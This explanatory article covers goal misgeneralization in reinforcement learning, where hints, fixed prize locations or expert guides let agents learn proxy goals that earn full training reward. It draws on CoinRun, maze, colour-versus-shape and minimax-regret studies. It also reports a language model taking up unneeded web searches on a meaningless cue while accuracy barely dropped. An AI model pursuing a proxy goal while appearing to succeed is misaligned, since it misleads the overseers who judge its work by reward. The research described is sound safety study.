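# How hints and features supplied by designers can hide what goal an AI agent learned

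## How a supplied feature can stand in for a goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries something, receives a score, and changes a little so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This is slow when the task is hard, so designers often give the program extra help, such as an arrow towards the destination, the coordinates of the next turn, or a companion that already knows the route. This help usually raises scores, but it also makes them harder to interpret. A program that has learned to find the destination can earn the same scores as one that has learned to follow the arrow, and the difference may not show until the arrow disappears or points the wrong way. Researchers have found versions of this problem in game players, driving software, robots and language models.

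### The vocabulary, in a corridor

In a hypothetical task, a robot starts in the middle of a corridor, five steps from each end. A coin toss decides which end holds a ball, and the robot has 20 steps to reach the ball.

The program that controls the robot is the *agent*, and everything else is its *environment*. At each step the agent receives an *observation* (such as a camera image), takes an action (a step left, a step right, or standing still) and gets a *reward*, a number that is 1 when the robot reaches the ball and 0 otherwise. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. *Training* adjusts the policy over many episodes so that the agent collects more reward.

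Observations are often incomplete. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it, so the same view of a door could come from many places. The survey also explains discounting, in which designers shrink a reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay, which makes speed matter. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86.

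A *supplied feature* is an input that designers chose, computed or added for the agent, as opposed to raw sensing of its surroundings. The camera image is raw sensing. If the simulator uses the ball's position to paint an arrow onto that image, the arrow is a supplied feature. It is also a *hint*, because it points to the right action. A feature *leaks* the answer when an agent could read the right action off it without doing the task. The corridor arrow leaks the whole answer. One way to confirm this is to train a policy on the arrow alone, with the rest of the image blacked out, and measure how much of the score remains. Such a model is a *partial-input baseline*, and here it would succeed in every training episode without ever seeing a ball.

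*Privileged information* is available to the agent, its teacher or its critic during training but will be missing in use. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) lists extra camera views, the simulator's internal state and expert policies as examples. A policy that reads this information directly can come to depend on it. A student that copies a teacher who sees more than the student does can suffer a loss known as the *imitation gap*. The safest recipient is the *critic*, a second network that estimates future reward and helps to judge the policy's actions during training. Ebi and colleagues prove that the critic may read any signal that depends on the environment's true state without biasing the policy's updates. If *h* is what the agent has seen and done so far, *a* is an action and *i* is the privileged signal, then the critic's ideal estimate *Q(h, i, a)*,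 averaged over the values of *i* that are possible given *h*, equals the ordinary estimate *Q(h, a)*. In the corridor, designers could therefore show the arrow to the critic and keep it off the camera image, so that the policy would still have to find the ball.

### What "goal" means here

The *intended goal* is what the designers are asking for, and the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it fairly when it says, "A reward signal defines the goal of the agent." But the reward signal is a poor guide to the goal the agent learns in training. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that earns the same reward in training because it coincides there with the intended one. For example, "go where the arrow points" is a proxy for "go to the ball" as long as the arrow is right.

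An agent can fail after a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations it met in training and those it meets later. It may stop acting competently, bumping into walls or standing still. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a different failure, which they call *goal misgeneralization*. The agent earns little reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that covers any learning system, with or without reinforcement learning. In the new setting, the system still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits a different goal instead. In one of their examples, an agent kept following a guide after the guide began to lead it wrong.

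Because the first definition says "appears" and the second says "fit", neither requires the agent to want anything. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, and they say the system needs no internal representation of the goal and no "desire" to pursue it. Several goals can fit the same behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly argues that many attributions of beliefs and goals from the outside can yield identical predictions in the situations of interest, and that there may be no fact about which of them is true. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching behaviour or by training a *probe*, a small model that reads a given quantity from a network's internal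 activity.

That argument may be right, but the behavioural notion of a goal still holds up reasonably well, because it depends only on what the robot does. Anyone can observe whether the robot ends up at the ball when the arrow points the other way.

Langosco and colleagues tried to formalize the idea that an agent is pursuing a goal. They compare the probability of a path under a goal-seeking policy with its probability under an arbitrary, unoptimized one. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a policy that walked to the goal's former location was a goal-seeker, and a 0.07 probability for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. In practice, researchers mostly look at where the agent goes and propose a goal that would explain it.

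A wrongly specified reward is a separate problem. If the designers had rewarded the robot for each step in the arrow's direction, a robot that followed a wrong arrow would be doing what they rewarded, and the reward would be at fault. In goal misgeneralization the reward is correct, and *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) treats this as the crucial difference. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by how the system scores. A system that exploits a bad reward scores highly on that reward, whereas a system that has misgeneralized scores poorly on the reward it was trained on.

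### Three policies that look alike

Put the arrow back on the camera image, always pointing to the ball in training, and consider three policies.

The *follower* walks in the arrow's direction to the end of the corridor and stops. The *seeker* ignores the arrow, spots the ball and walks to it. The *checker* walks in the arrow's direction, looks for the ball when it arrives, and turns back if the ball is not there.

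The table shows what each does when the arrow is correct, blank, random (set once per episode by a coin toss) or reversed. With a blank arrow, the follower and the checker pick a direction by coin toss. A failed episode runs to the limit, so it counts as 20 steps.

| Arrow | Follower: success | Follower: mean steps | Seeker: success | Seeker: mean steps | Checker: success | Checker: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
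| Correct | 100% | 5 | 100% | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| Blank | 50% | 12.5 | 100% | 5 | 100% | 10 |
| Random | 50% | 12.5 | 100% | 5 | 100% | 10 |
| Reversed | 0% | 20 | 100% | 5 | 100% | 15 |

The checker's 15 steps are five to the wrong end and ten back. Its 10 is the average of 5 and 15.

Blanking the arrow is a *removal test*, which deletes the hint to see whether the agent still reaches the goal. Reversing it is a *conflict test*, which makes the hint point somewhere other than the intended goal. Both tests expose the follower's *shortcut*, a rule that works on the training data by using a cue that need not hold elsewhere, but the conflict test gives clearer evidence. In a corridor with two ends, an agent choosing at random would reach the ball 50% of the time. A seeker with poor eyesight might do the same, so someone who saw only the blank row could mistake the follower for an agent with the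 right goal and mediocre skills. The follower's 0% on the conflict test is much harder to explain as a lack of skill, because an agent has to be quite good at something to miss the ball every time.

The step limit can also hide the difference between the checker and the follower. With a limit of 20 steps, the checker always has time to correct itself. If the limit is 12, it fails whenever its first guess is wrong, so its success rates are 100, 50, 50 and 0 percent, identical to the follower's. An experimenter who recorded only success would then conclude that the checker was chasing the arrow.

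### Evidence or target

The follower and the checker both use the arrow, and both behave differently when it changes. The follower treats the arrow as its target and stops wherever it leads, while the checker is looking for the ball and uses the arrow as evidence of where the ball is until it gets better evidence. So if changing a hint changes an agent's behaviour, that shows the agent relies on the hint, but not yet what goal it is pursuing.

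Robotics has a close counterpart to the corridor arrow. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots whose policies receive a direction and a distance to the goal instead of its raw coordinates. Both are measured in a space that the critic learns from the robot's own movements. The researchers tested whether the policies used the direction by changing only that input. A wheeled robot in a U-shaped maze succeeded 45.8% of the time with the correct direction and 0.2% with the reversed one, across three trained policies, 42 pairs of start and goal and four initial headings. Success also fell substantially when the direction was set to zero, turned at right angles or pointed towards another goal. In a puck-pushing task, reversing the direction cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%. The robot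 still touched the puck frequently, so it had kept the skill, but it sent the puck to the wrong place.

These numbers look like the follower's column, but they aren't evidence of a misplaced goal, because the distance is the policy's only input about where the goal is. There is no ball for it to detect, so it could not have been a checker however well it learned. When a supplied feature is the agent's only source of information about the goal, that feature works as part of the instruction, and the designers wanted the agent to follow it.

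The system in *Ask When It Pays* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the checker. A household robot must find one particular object, such as a certain laptop, among several of the same kind, and it may ask questions of an oracle that knows which one is right. The oracle replies in ordinary language and never gives coordinates, compass angles or direct commands, because the designers did not want questions to replace navigation. The robot keeps the answers in memory, along with the rooms it has visited and the moves that failed. It can ask whether an object in view is the target, and the oracle says yes only if the robot is facing the right object from within three metres. The robot normally stops when it gets this confirmation, but it may also stop when a spatial hint places it close enough, which makes it slightly more like the follower.

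Zhao and colleagues also penalize requests for help. Each question about the route multiplies the score for a successful episode by about 0.79, because a plain success rate cannot distinguish a robot that resolves an ambiguity efficiently from one that relies on the oracle throughout. They prompted the robot's language model but did not train it for the task, so the robot's caution about hints comes from the design. Their work therefore does not show whether an agent would learn that caution from reward alone.

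### Why the training reward cannot choose

When the arrow is correct, as in the first row of the table, the follower, the seeker and the checker all reach the ball in five steps every time. With a discount factor of 0.99, each earns 0.951 per episode. Any method that selects policies by their training reward therefore cannot distinguish between the three, and more episodes of the same kind will not change that.

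When two rules fit the training data equally well, something else has to determine which one the agent learns. Shah and colleagues point to random effects, such as the network's starting weights, and to *inductive biases*, which are a learner's built-in preferences among such rules. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it uses simpler features or because it brings reward more often along the way. By that reasoning, an agent in the corridor will probably learn to follow the arrows, because an arrow is a crisp mark that looks the same in every episode, while the ball is a few distant pixels. But this is a guess about a particular network. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not predict which goal will emerge, only that more than one could.

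A toy example of theirs, which involves no neural network, shows how little the data can constrain which goal is learned. A booking assistant describes flights by three features chosen by its designers: cost, number of stops, and whether the flight is at night. It then searches for weights on those features that reproduce the past choices of a customer, Alice. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. In both training examples, she took a non-stop night flight when every alternative had a stop. The weights 1, −5 and 2 also reproduce those choices perfectly, because the dislike of stops is enough to explain both. An assistant that learns these weights will book flights as though Alice enjoyed paying more and flying at night.

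Reinforcement learning has a further difficulty, which is that the agent's own actions decide what it trains on. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes shortcuts in such agents as habits, effective only along the paths the agent typically follows. The corridor has a clean instance. Once a policy reliably walks with a correct arrow, it never again stands at the empty end, so nothing in its later training bears on what it would do there. Turning back is the one thing that distinguishes the checker from the follower, and training neither rewards nor punishes it. (Early on, while the agent still wanders, it will sometimes reach the empty end, and some of what it learns there may last.)

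A reliable hint can also leave a skill unlearned, because a policy that follows the arrow can score perfectly without learning what a ball looks like. Whether the follower's failure is one of goals or of capability then depends on the definition. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if quick tuning would make it do the task well. They would call the failure one of goals if the follower could learn to walk to visible balls after a little extra training, and one of capability if it would have to learn to recognize balls from scratch. Langosco and colleagues do not require this, so on their definition a robot that walks briskly to the wrong end has a goal failure in both cases.

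### A few wrong arrows

The obvious repair is to let the arrow be wrong now and then. Suppose that in a share *e* of training episodes it points at random. The follower still succeeds in all the other episodes and, by luck, in half of these, so its expected success is

(1 − *e*) + *e*/2 = 1 − *e*/2.

With *e* at 2%, the follower reaches the ball 99% of the time. The seeker and the checker reach it every time, so the reward now favours them, but only by one percentage point. Many engineers would consider the task solved at 99%.

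Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this into a theorem. Call an episode *distinguishing* if pursuing the proxy goal there can reduce reward, let α be the share of such episodes in training, and put reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Real training finds only a policy whose average reward is within some margin ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, then some policy meets that standard while pursuing the proxy goal everywhere. In the corridor, a random arrow is wrong half the time, so α is *e*/2, which is exactly the average reward the follower loses. The theorem shows that training could settle on such a policy, but not how often it does.

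In experiments with a simulated mouse in three kinds of grid maze, ordinary training kept producing agents with the wrong goal in two of them until around 10% of the training mazes distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In the third, about 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% greatly improved results for an agent in the game CoinRun, so there is evidently no single percentage that is safe in every environment.

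Language models also have thresholds. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, and gave it a web search tool and a Python interpreter. They attached a meaningless cue to the factual questions, such as an instruction to put the final answer inside certain tags. Then they attached the same cue to mathematics problems, where a web search is no use. On one set of problems, the search rate rose from 1.7% without the cue to 23.4% with it. When only 90% or 80% of the cue's appearances in training came with questions suited to search, the rise was still about 12 percentage points. At 70% it was zero. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact position of the threshold is uncertain.

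The reward in that study depended on the final answer, which an unnecessary search often does not harm. With a cue that imitated a web index tag, the search rate on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 0.9% to 40.1%, while accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the shortcut. The shortcut formed for the search tool, which the model had learned to use well, but not for the Python tool, with which it made little progress. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents may become more prone to such shortcuts as they become more competent. The effect almost disappeared when they added a penalty for each tool call that a second model judged unnecessary.

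Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the policy against an adversary that picks the episodes where its regret is highest. *Regret* is the gap between what a policy earns in an episode and what the best policy would have earned there. Ordinary training maximizes average reward instead, so rare failures have little effect. In the corridor, the adversary would pick only episodes with reversed arrows, and the follower's score would fall from 99% to 0%. They prove that a policy close to the best possible on this worst-case measure cannot misgeneralize badly on the episodes the adversary can choose from. Working versions held up better than ordinary training in most of their tests, but they still failed when distinguishing mazes were very rare or when the estimates of regret were poor. The adversary also needs a way to get episodes with a wrong arrow, either by drawing them from the training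 pool or by editing other episodes.

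## Game agents that learned a place or a colour instead of the prize

The painted arrow in the corridor showed where the ball was. Designers can also reveal where a game's prize is by always putting it in the same place. Langosco and colleagues deliberately built games with such regularities, trained agents in them with a correct reward, and then changed the regularities to see what the agents had been pursuing. These were the first experiments to show trained agents keeping their skills while pursuing the wrong goal.

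The games come from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen. Each typically trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, so it could not succeed by memorizing a few routes. But varying the walls and monsters does not distinguish between two goals that coincide in every level.

### Coins, cheese and keys

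In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin, which ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved it to a random reachable spot. The agent crossed the level competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

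An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the researchers also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agent missed it less often than that, which suggests that the coin influenced its behaviour slightly.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels was enough to sharply reduce how often the agent missed it, and larger shares helped further. The researchers separately counted how often the agent died or got stuck, so that they would not mistake a lack of skill for a wrong goal.

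In the second game, a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. In the test it could be anywhere, but the mouse still went to the corner. Adding a little variety to the training helped less than in the first game. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. A plausible reason is that a mouse that heads for the corner still ends up close to the cheese.

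In the third game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, with a reward for each chest and none for keys. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. The game shows the keys the agent is carrying as icons in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes treated these icons as more keys and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them.

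### Move right, or reach the wall?

The CoinRun agent may have learned to move right or to go to the tall wall at the end, since either goal would explain the same runs. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues looked at the critic's estimates of future reward as well as the policy.

They averaged the critic's estimates over 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A map of the pixels that most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, so the critic had apparently learned to value the wall.

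The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent walked straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate typically peaked just before it. A policy that shared the critic's proxy, closeness to the wall, would have stopped there or come back, so the agent's policy was to move right instead.

This is surprising because the two networks share the layers that process the image, and the policy learns from the critic's estimates. Langosco and colleagues call the policy's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". So the policy could learn the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the right one.

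### The arithmetic of goal-directedness

All of this assumes that the agent is pursuing something, which is what the formal test of goal-directedness is meant to check. On its *agent* explanation of a path through the small grid, the policy has some square as its goal and heads for it, with a certain rate of random steps. On the *device* explanation, the policy is a fixed table of reactions to whatever kind of cell is in front of it. If τ is the path, *R* a possible goal and *d* a possible device, then

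*p*<sub>agent</sub>(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*) and *p*<sub>device</sub>(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*),

where η is the probability given to each goal or device in advance. Langosco and colleagues made every goal equally likely, did the same for devices, and averaged over all rates of random steps.

The path to the goal's former location was roughly eight million times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. The device explanation fit slightly better for the policy that got stuck when its starting point moved.

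The test has two weaknesses. First, the researchers scripted these paths, as shortest routes and random walks, to imitate the behaviour they had seen in trained agents. The calculation therefore shows that the formula can tell clear cases apart, but it does not directly test the CoinRun agent. Second, the formula classifies a policy with the right goal the same way as one with the wrong goal, since both move toward a goal. The definition separates them by the low reward that the misgeneralizing policy earns, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define "low". This hardly matters for an agent that runs past the only coin in the level, but it matters more for the key collector, which still opens some of the chests.

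### The gem and the vanishing line

In the fourth game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random spot in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

Whether this goal is wrong depends on what the designers intended. In training, the yellow object and the line were the same thing, so the reward was equally correct for both goals. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

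When Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tried to reproduce this apparent preference for colour over shape in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, they found that the agent often couldn't see the line at all. The game draws its picture at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In the largest mazes, this leaves each square only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made the line disappear completely about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. In many tests, then, the agent could see a gem but no line to compare it with. Nobody meant the shrinking as a hint, but it favoured the gem before the agent had made any choice.

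Two smaller flaws were that the red line had a few yellow pixels on it and that the gem was a slightly different yellow from the line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek corrected these problems by using new objects in pure colours and by using mazes of five squares by five, in which both objects were always visible. Training took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that sets the network's starting weights and the sequence of training levels. They tested each agent on 1,000 new levels. Most of the agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, while several had no preference and navigated just as well. The effect was therefore real, although the shrinking had made the original evidence for it weaker than it looked.

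When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, however, many agents chose the line, so their preference was not quite for colour over shape. The researchers attribute this to the way a computer stores an image, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. An agent that relies on the green grid will still see a green line clearly, whereas one that relies on the red grid will choose the yellow gem.

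To check this, they trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. Roughly half the agents preferred each. How strongly an agent preferred green to red accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. So a good part of the apparent preference for colour depended on which grid the agent happened to use, and changing the seed alone could change which grid that was.

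This explanation is incomplete. A red line on black appears in only one grid, so agents trained on it should have had no such choice to make, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected them to keep choosing lines. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents also split about evenly between the two, and the researchers say they cannot explain why.

They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A researcher who tests a single agent could easily pick an unusual one.

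### Six copies of a dish

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made this kind of bias adjustable. In one of their mazes, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which sits on a dish in most training levels. The agent sees a stack of grids instead of a picture. One grid marks the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese, while six identical grids mark the dish. The five extra copies add no information, but they make the dish easier for the network to detect.

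With a single grid for the dish, ordinary training was fairly resistant to the wrong goal, even when the cheese and dish were rarely apart. Adding copies of that grid made training much more likely to produce an agent that went for the dish. The threshold of about 1%, below which ordinary training began to fail in this maze, therefore depends on how the maze is shown to the agent.

Their remedy, training against an adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret, was much less sensitive to the number of copies. The simpler of their two versions keeps a list of 4,096 levels. In some rounds, the program draws new levels from the training pool, runs the policy on them without training it, and estimates the policy's regret on each. The levels with the highest regret stay on the list. In other rounds, the policy trains on levels from the list.

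Suppose the policy has learned to go for the dish. When the cheese is on the dish, the policy does as well as possible, so its regret is near zero and the level soon drops off the list. When the cheese is elsewhere, the policy reaches the dish and the episode ends with no reward, although it could have earned one. Its regret is high, so the level stays on the list, and the policy keeps training on it until it learns to go for the cheese.

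The more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the levels on the list. Each copy gets 12 random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, but the cheese and the dish stay in place. So once ACCEL finds one level that separates the cheese from the dish, it can produce many more.

In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. Ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. In the dish maze, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training helped less in the rarest cases than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

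Calculating exact regret, however, requires the best possible score on each level, which a program can work out for a small maze by finding the shortest path. A practical estimate instead uses the best score the policy has ever achieved on that level, minus its current average. This estimate failed in the game of keys and chests. Where chests are scarce, the policy seldom does well by luck, so its best score stays low and its estimated regret is small. The adversary therefore neglected the levels it should have chosen, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

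In the corner maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried picking the levels where the policy scored worst, without estimating the best possible score. The list filled up with levels in which walls cut the cheese off completely. These made up about 80% of the list in most runs, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels in the pool, and the agents learned very little. Regret avoids this problem because it measures the gap between the best possible score and the policy's score, which is zero on a level that cannot be solved.

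If the pool contains no level that separates the goals, ACCEL's standard edits cannot create one, because they never separate the cheese from the dish or move the cheese out of the corner. When the researchers allowed edits that could do so, ACCEL succeeded without any such levels in the pool. But somebody has to include those edits, and the reward has to be correct in the unusual levels they produce.

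### Preferences that depend on the past

Each of these experiments set one proxy against one intended goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, took on the broader problem of using an agent's training history to predict what it will pursue in new situations.

The researchers trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second. The researchers then tested all 108 agents on pairs of objects, including some objects in a colour and shapes that no agent had trained on as a goal. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs and recorded which object, if any, the agent reached first.

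Training did not require an agent to be consistent about such pairs. To test whether it was, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, a rating used for chess players, for each agent. If an agent's choices are coherent, the scores from some pairs should predict its choices in others. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the rest. This figure is an average over 298 agents, including another 190 that trained with a distracting second object or served as further training variants. It excludes pairs that were nearly tied.

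Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of the gem result. Crosses attracted the agents most, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, attracted them least. Brown and Young attribute this to a known bias in image-processing networks of this type. How the objects were drawn may also matter, since each of theirs filled a square 16 pixels wide, while the lines and gems in the largest Procgen mazes had two or three pixels to show their shape.

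Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, even though the second stage had never rewarded them. When the two goals shared a feature, as with a red diamond followed by a red cross, the agent came to value red more but cared far less about crosses than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulates training on those. An object's value *v* is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and the probability that the agent goes for it when it is the only object is *e*<sup>*v*</sup>/(1 + *e*<sup>*v*</sup>). Simulated training pushes up the value of the goal, *g*, until it reaches a ceiling of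 1/τ, where τ represents how imperfectly agents pursue their goals. Anything that resembles the goal rises with it. If *K*(*x*, *g*) measures how similar the network finds *x* and *g*, then training to the ceiling changes the value of *x* as follows:

*v*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) = *v*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) + (1/τ − *v*<sub>old</sub>(*g*)) × *K*(*x*, *g*)/*K*(*g*, *g*).

The bracket shows why an earlier goal can block a later one. With the fitted τ of 0.698, the ceiling is about 1.43. If all values start at zero, training on a red diamond raises the red cross's value to 0.60, because the cross is also red. Training on the red cross can then add only 0.83, so the cross shape gains less. The table shows this calculation with the fitted similarities.

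| Training history | Red | Cross shape | Red cross | Blue cross | Red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | 1.43 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 1.43 | 0.28 | 0.88 |

Both simulated agents value the red cross equally, so they would look the same on their final training task. But they would tend to choose differently between a blue cross and a red ring. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*, and the method resembles a standard model of animal conditioning.

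The model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents. It identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear-cut pairs counting episodes in which the agent reached neither object, and in 79.03% without them. These figures come from the same agents the model was fitted to, but its error barely rose when the researchers held back a quarter of the training histories. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two much better than chance. A version that used only the most recent goal did clearly worse, at 77.28% on the first measure. A version that used both goals but not their order reached 87.10%, so order seems to matter rather little overall, but a great deal in particular cases.

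The main weakness is that Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that testing many combinations of colours and shapes serves a similar purpose to repeating runs, which is reasonable for the average patterns. The argument is weaker for any one agent, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed only the seed and got agents with different preferences. The model also covers only one type of network, one training algorithm and at most two stages of training, in mazes where every goal is a colour plus a shape.

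## An agent that followed a guide who knew the answer

In the games described so far, an agent could find the prize by its usual place or colour. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2022) trained an agent in worlds whose layout kept changing, so the layout didn't reveal the answer, but they also supplied a guide that knew it. They wanted an agent that could pick up a new task by watching another player do it, an ability they call *cultural transmission*. Their agent could do this and could carry on for some time after the guide had gone, but it would also follow a guide that was always wrong.

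### Spheres in a hidden order

The agent moves around a simulated square of bumpy ground, up to 37 metres across, with obstacles to walk around or jump over. The square usually contains four or five coloured spheres, which the agent must visit repeatedly in a particular order. The simulator picks the positions, colours and order at random and does not give the agent the order.

The agent always gets a reward of 1 for the first sphere it enters. After that, it gets 1 for entering the next sphere in the order and −1 for entering a wrong one. It gets nothing for going back into the sphere it has just left. After a mistake, the agent carries on as if the wrong sphere had been its first. The order is a loop that the agent may follow in either direction. With *n* spheres, an order picked at random has a 2/(*n* − 1)! chance of being right, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve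 for five.

An agent on its own therefore has to make mistakes that lower its reward to find the order. Agents trained without a guide learned to avoid the spheres altogether. So the researchers added an *expert bot*, a scripted player that receives the correct order from the simulator and follows it. The bot's movements reveal the whole order, so an agent can collect the rewards just by entering the same spheres.

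The agent senses its surroundings with a simulated laser scanner that sends out a 14-by-14 grid of rays. Each ray returns the type of the first object it hits, the distance to that object and, for a sphere, its colour. The agent also receives its reward from the previous step, so it has the information it needs to notice its own mistakes. Its network has a memory that carries information from one step to the next.

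With these inputs alone, agents treated the bot as background and scored nothing. The researchers therefore added an *attention loss*, an extra error that training tries to reduce. At each step, the network predicts where the bot is relative to the agent, and a separate sensor supplies the correct answer. The policy never reads that sensor, so the agent doesn't need it after training. The attention loss pushes the network to keep track of the bot, perhaps much as the extra copies of the dish drew the mouse's network to the dish. It does not reward following, since an agent could predict the bot's position perfectly while walking away from it.

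### Hiding the guide

An agent that can always follow the bot has no reason to remember the route, so Bhoopchand and colleagues used *expert dropout*, which hides the bot for part of an episode. For their best agent, the bot vanished or reappeared at random, on average between 2 and 40 times in an episode of 1,800 steps. An agent that only copies the bot's movements stops earning reward while the bot is hidden, but one that has memorized the route can continue.

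Dropout also serves as a removal test. The researchers measured the agent's score with the bot present throughout (*A*<sub>full</sub>), for the first half of the episode (*A*<sub>half</sub>) and never (*A*<sub>solo</sub>). If *E* is the expert's own score, then the *cultural-transmission score* is

CT = ½ (*A*<sub>full</sub> − *A*<sub>solo</sub>)/*E* + ½ (*A*<sub>half</sub> − *A*<sub>solo</sub>)/*E*.

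The table works this out for five idealized agents, with their scores as shares of the expert's.

| Agent | Bot throughout | Bot for half | No bot | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pure follower | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follower that remembers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clumsy follower with a patchy memory | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follower that remembers and can partly manage alone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

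The independent agent gains nothing from the bot, so both differences are zero. The pure follower matches the expert while the bot is there and then earns nothing, so it scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. An agent that remembers the order loses nothing when the bot leaves, so it scores 1.

The clumsy follower gets the same score as the pure one, a weakness that Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge. The last row matters more for what came later, because an agent that can partly work out the order for itself gets a lower cultural-transmission score even though it is better equipped to cope with a bad guide.

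### Four phases of training

In a small, empty world with four spheres, the agent's cultural-transmission score rose and fell during training, and the researchers distinguished four phases. In the first, the agent learned to move and explore but earned little. In the second, it learned to follow the bot, and the score climbed to 0.75. In the third, it learned to remember the order, and the score approached 1.

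In the fourth phase, the score fell back towards 0 while the agent's reward kept rising. The agent had learned to try out spheres, work out the order from the results and then repeat it, with or without the bot. It even outperformed the bot, because the bot walks through the centre of each sphere when touching the edge is enough, as Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) explain in a later version of the study, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*.

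The researchers were studying imitation, so they did not want their best agent to reach this fourth phase. To prevent it, they adjusted the difficulty automatically so that copying the bot would remain more rewarding than working alone. When the cultural-transmission score rose above 0.85, the program allowed larger, bumpier and more cluttered worlds, and when the score fell below 0.75, it made them easier again. The reward never changed, but this schedule favoured an agent that depended on its guide.

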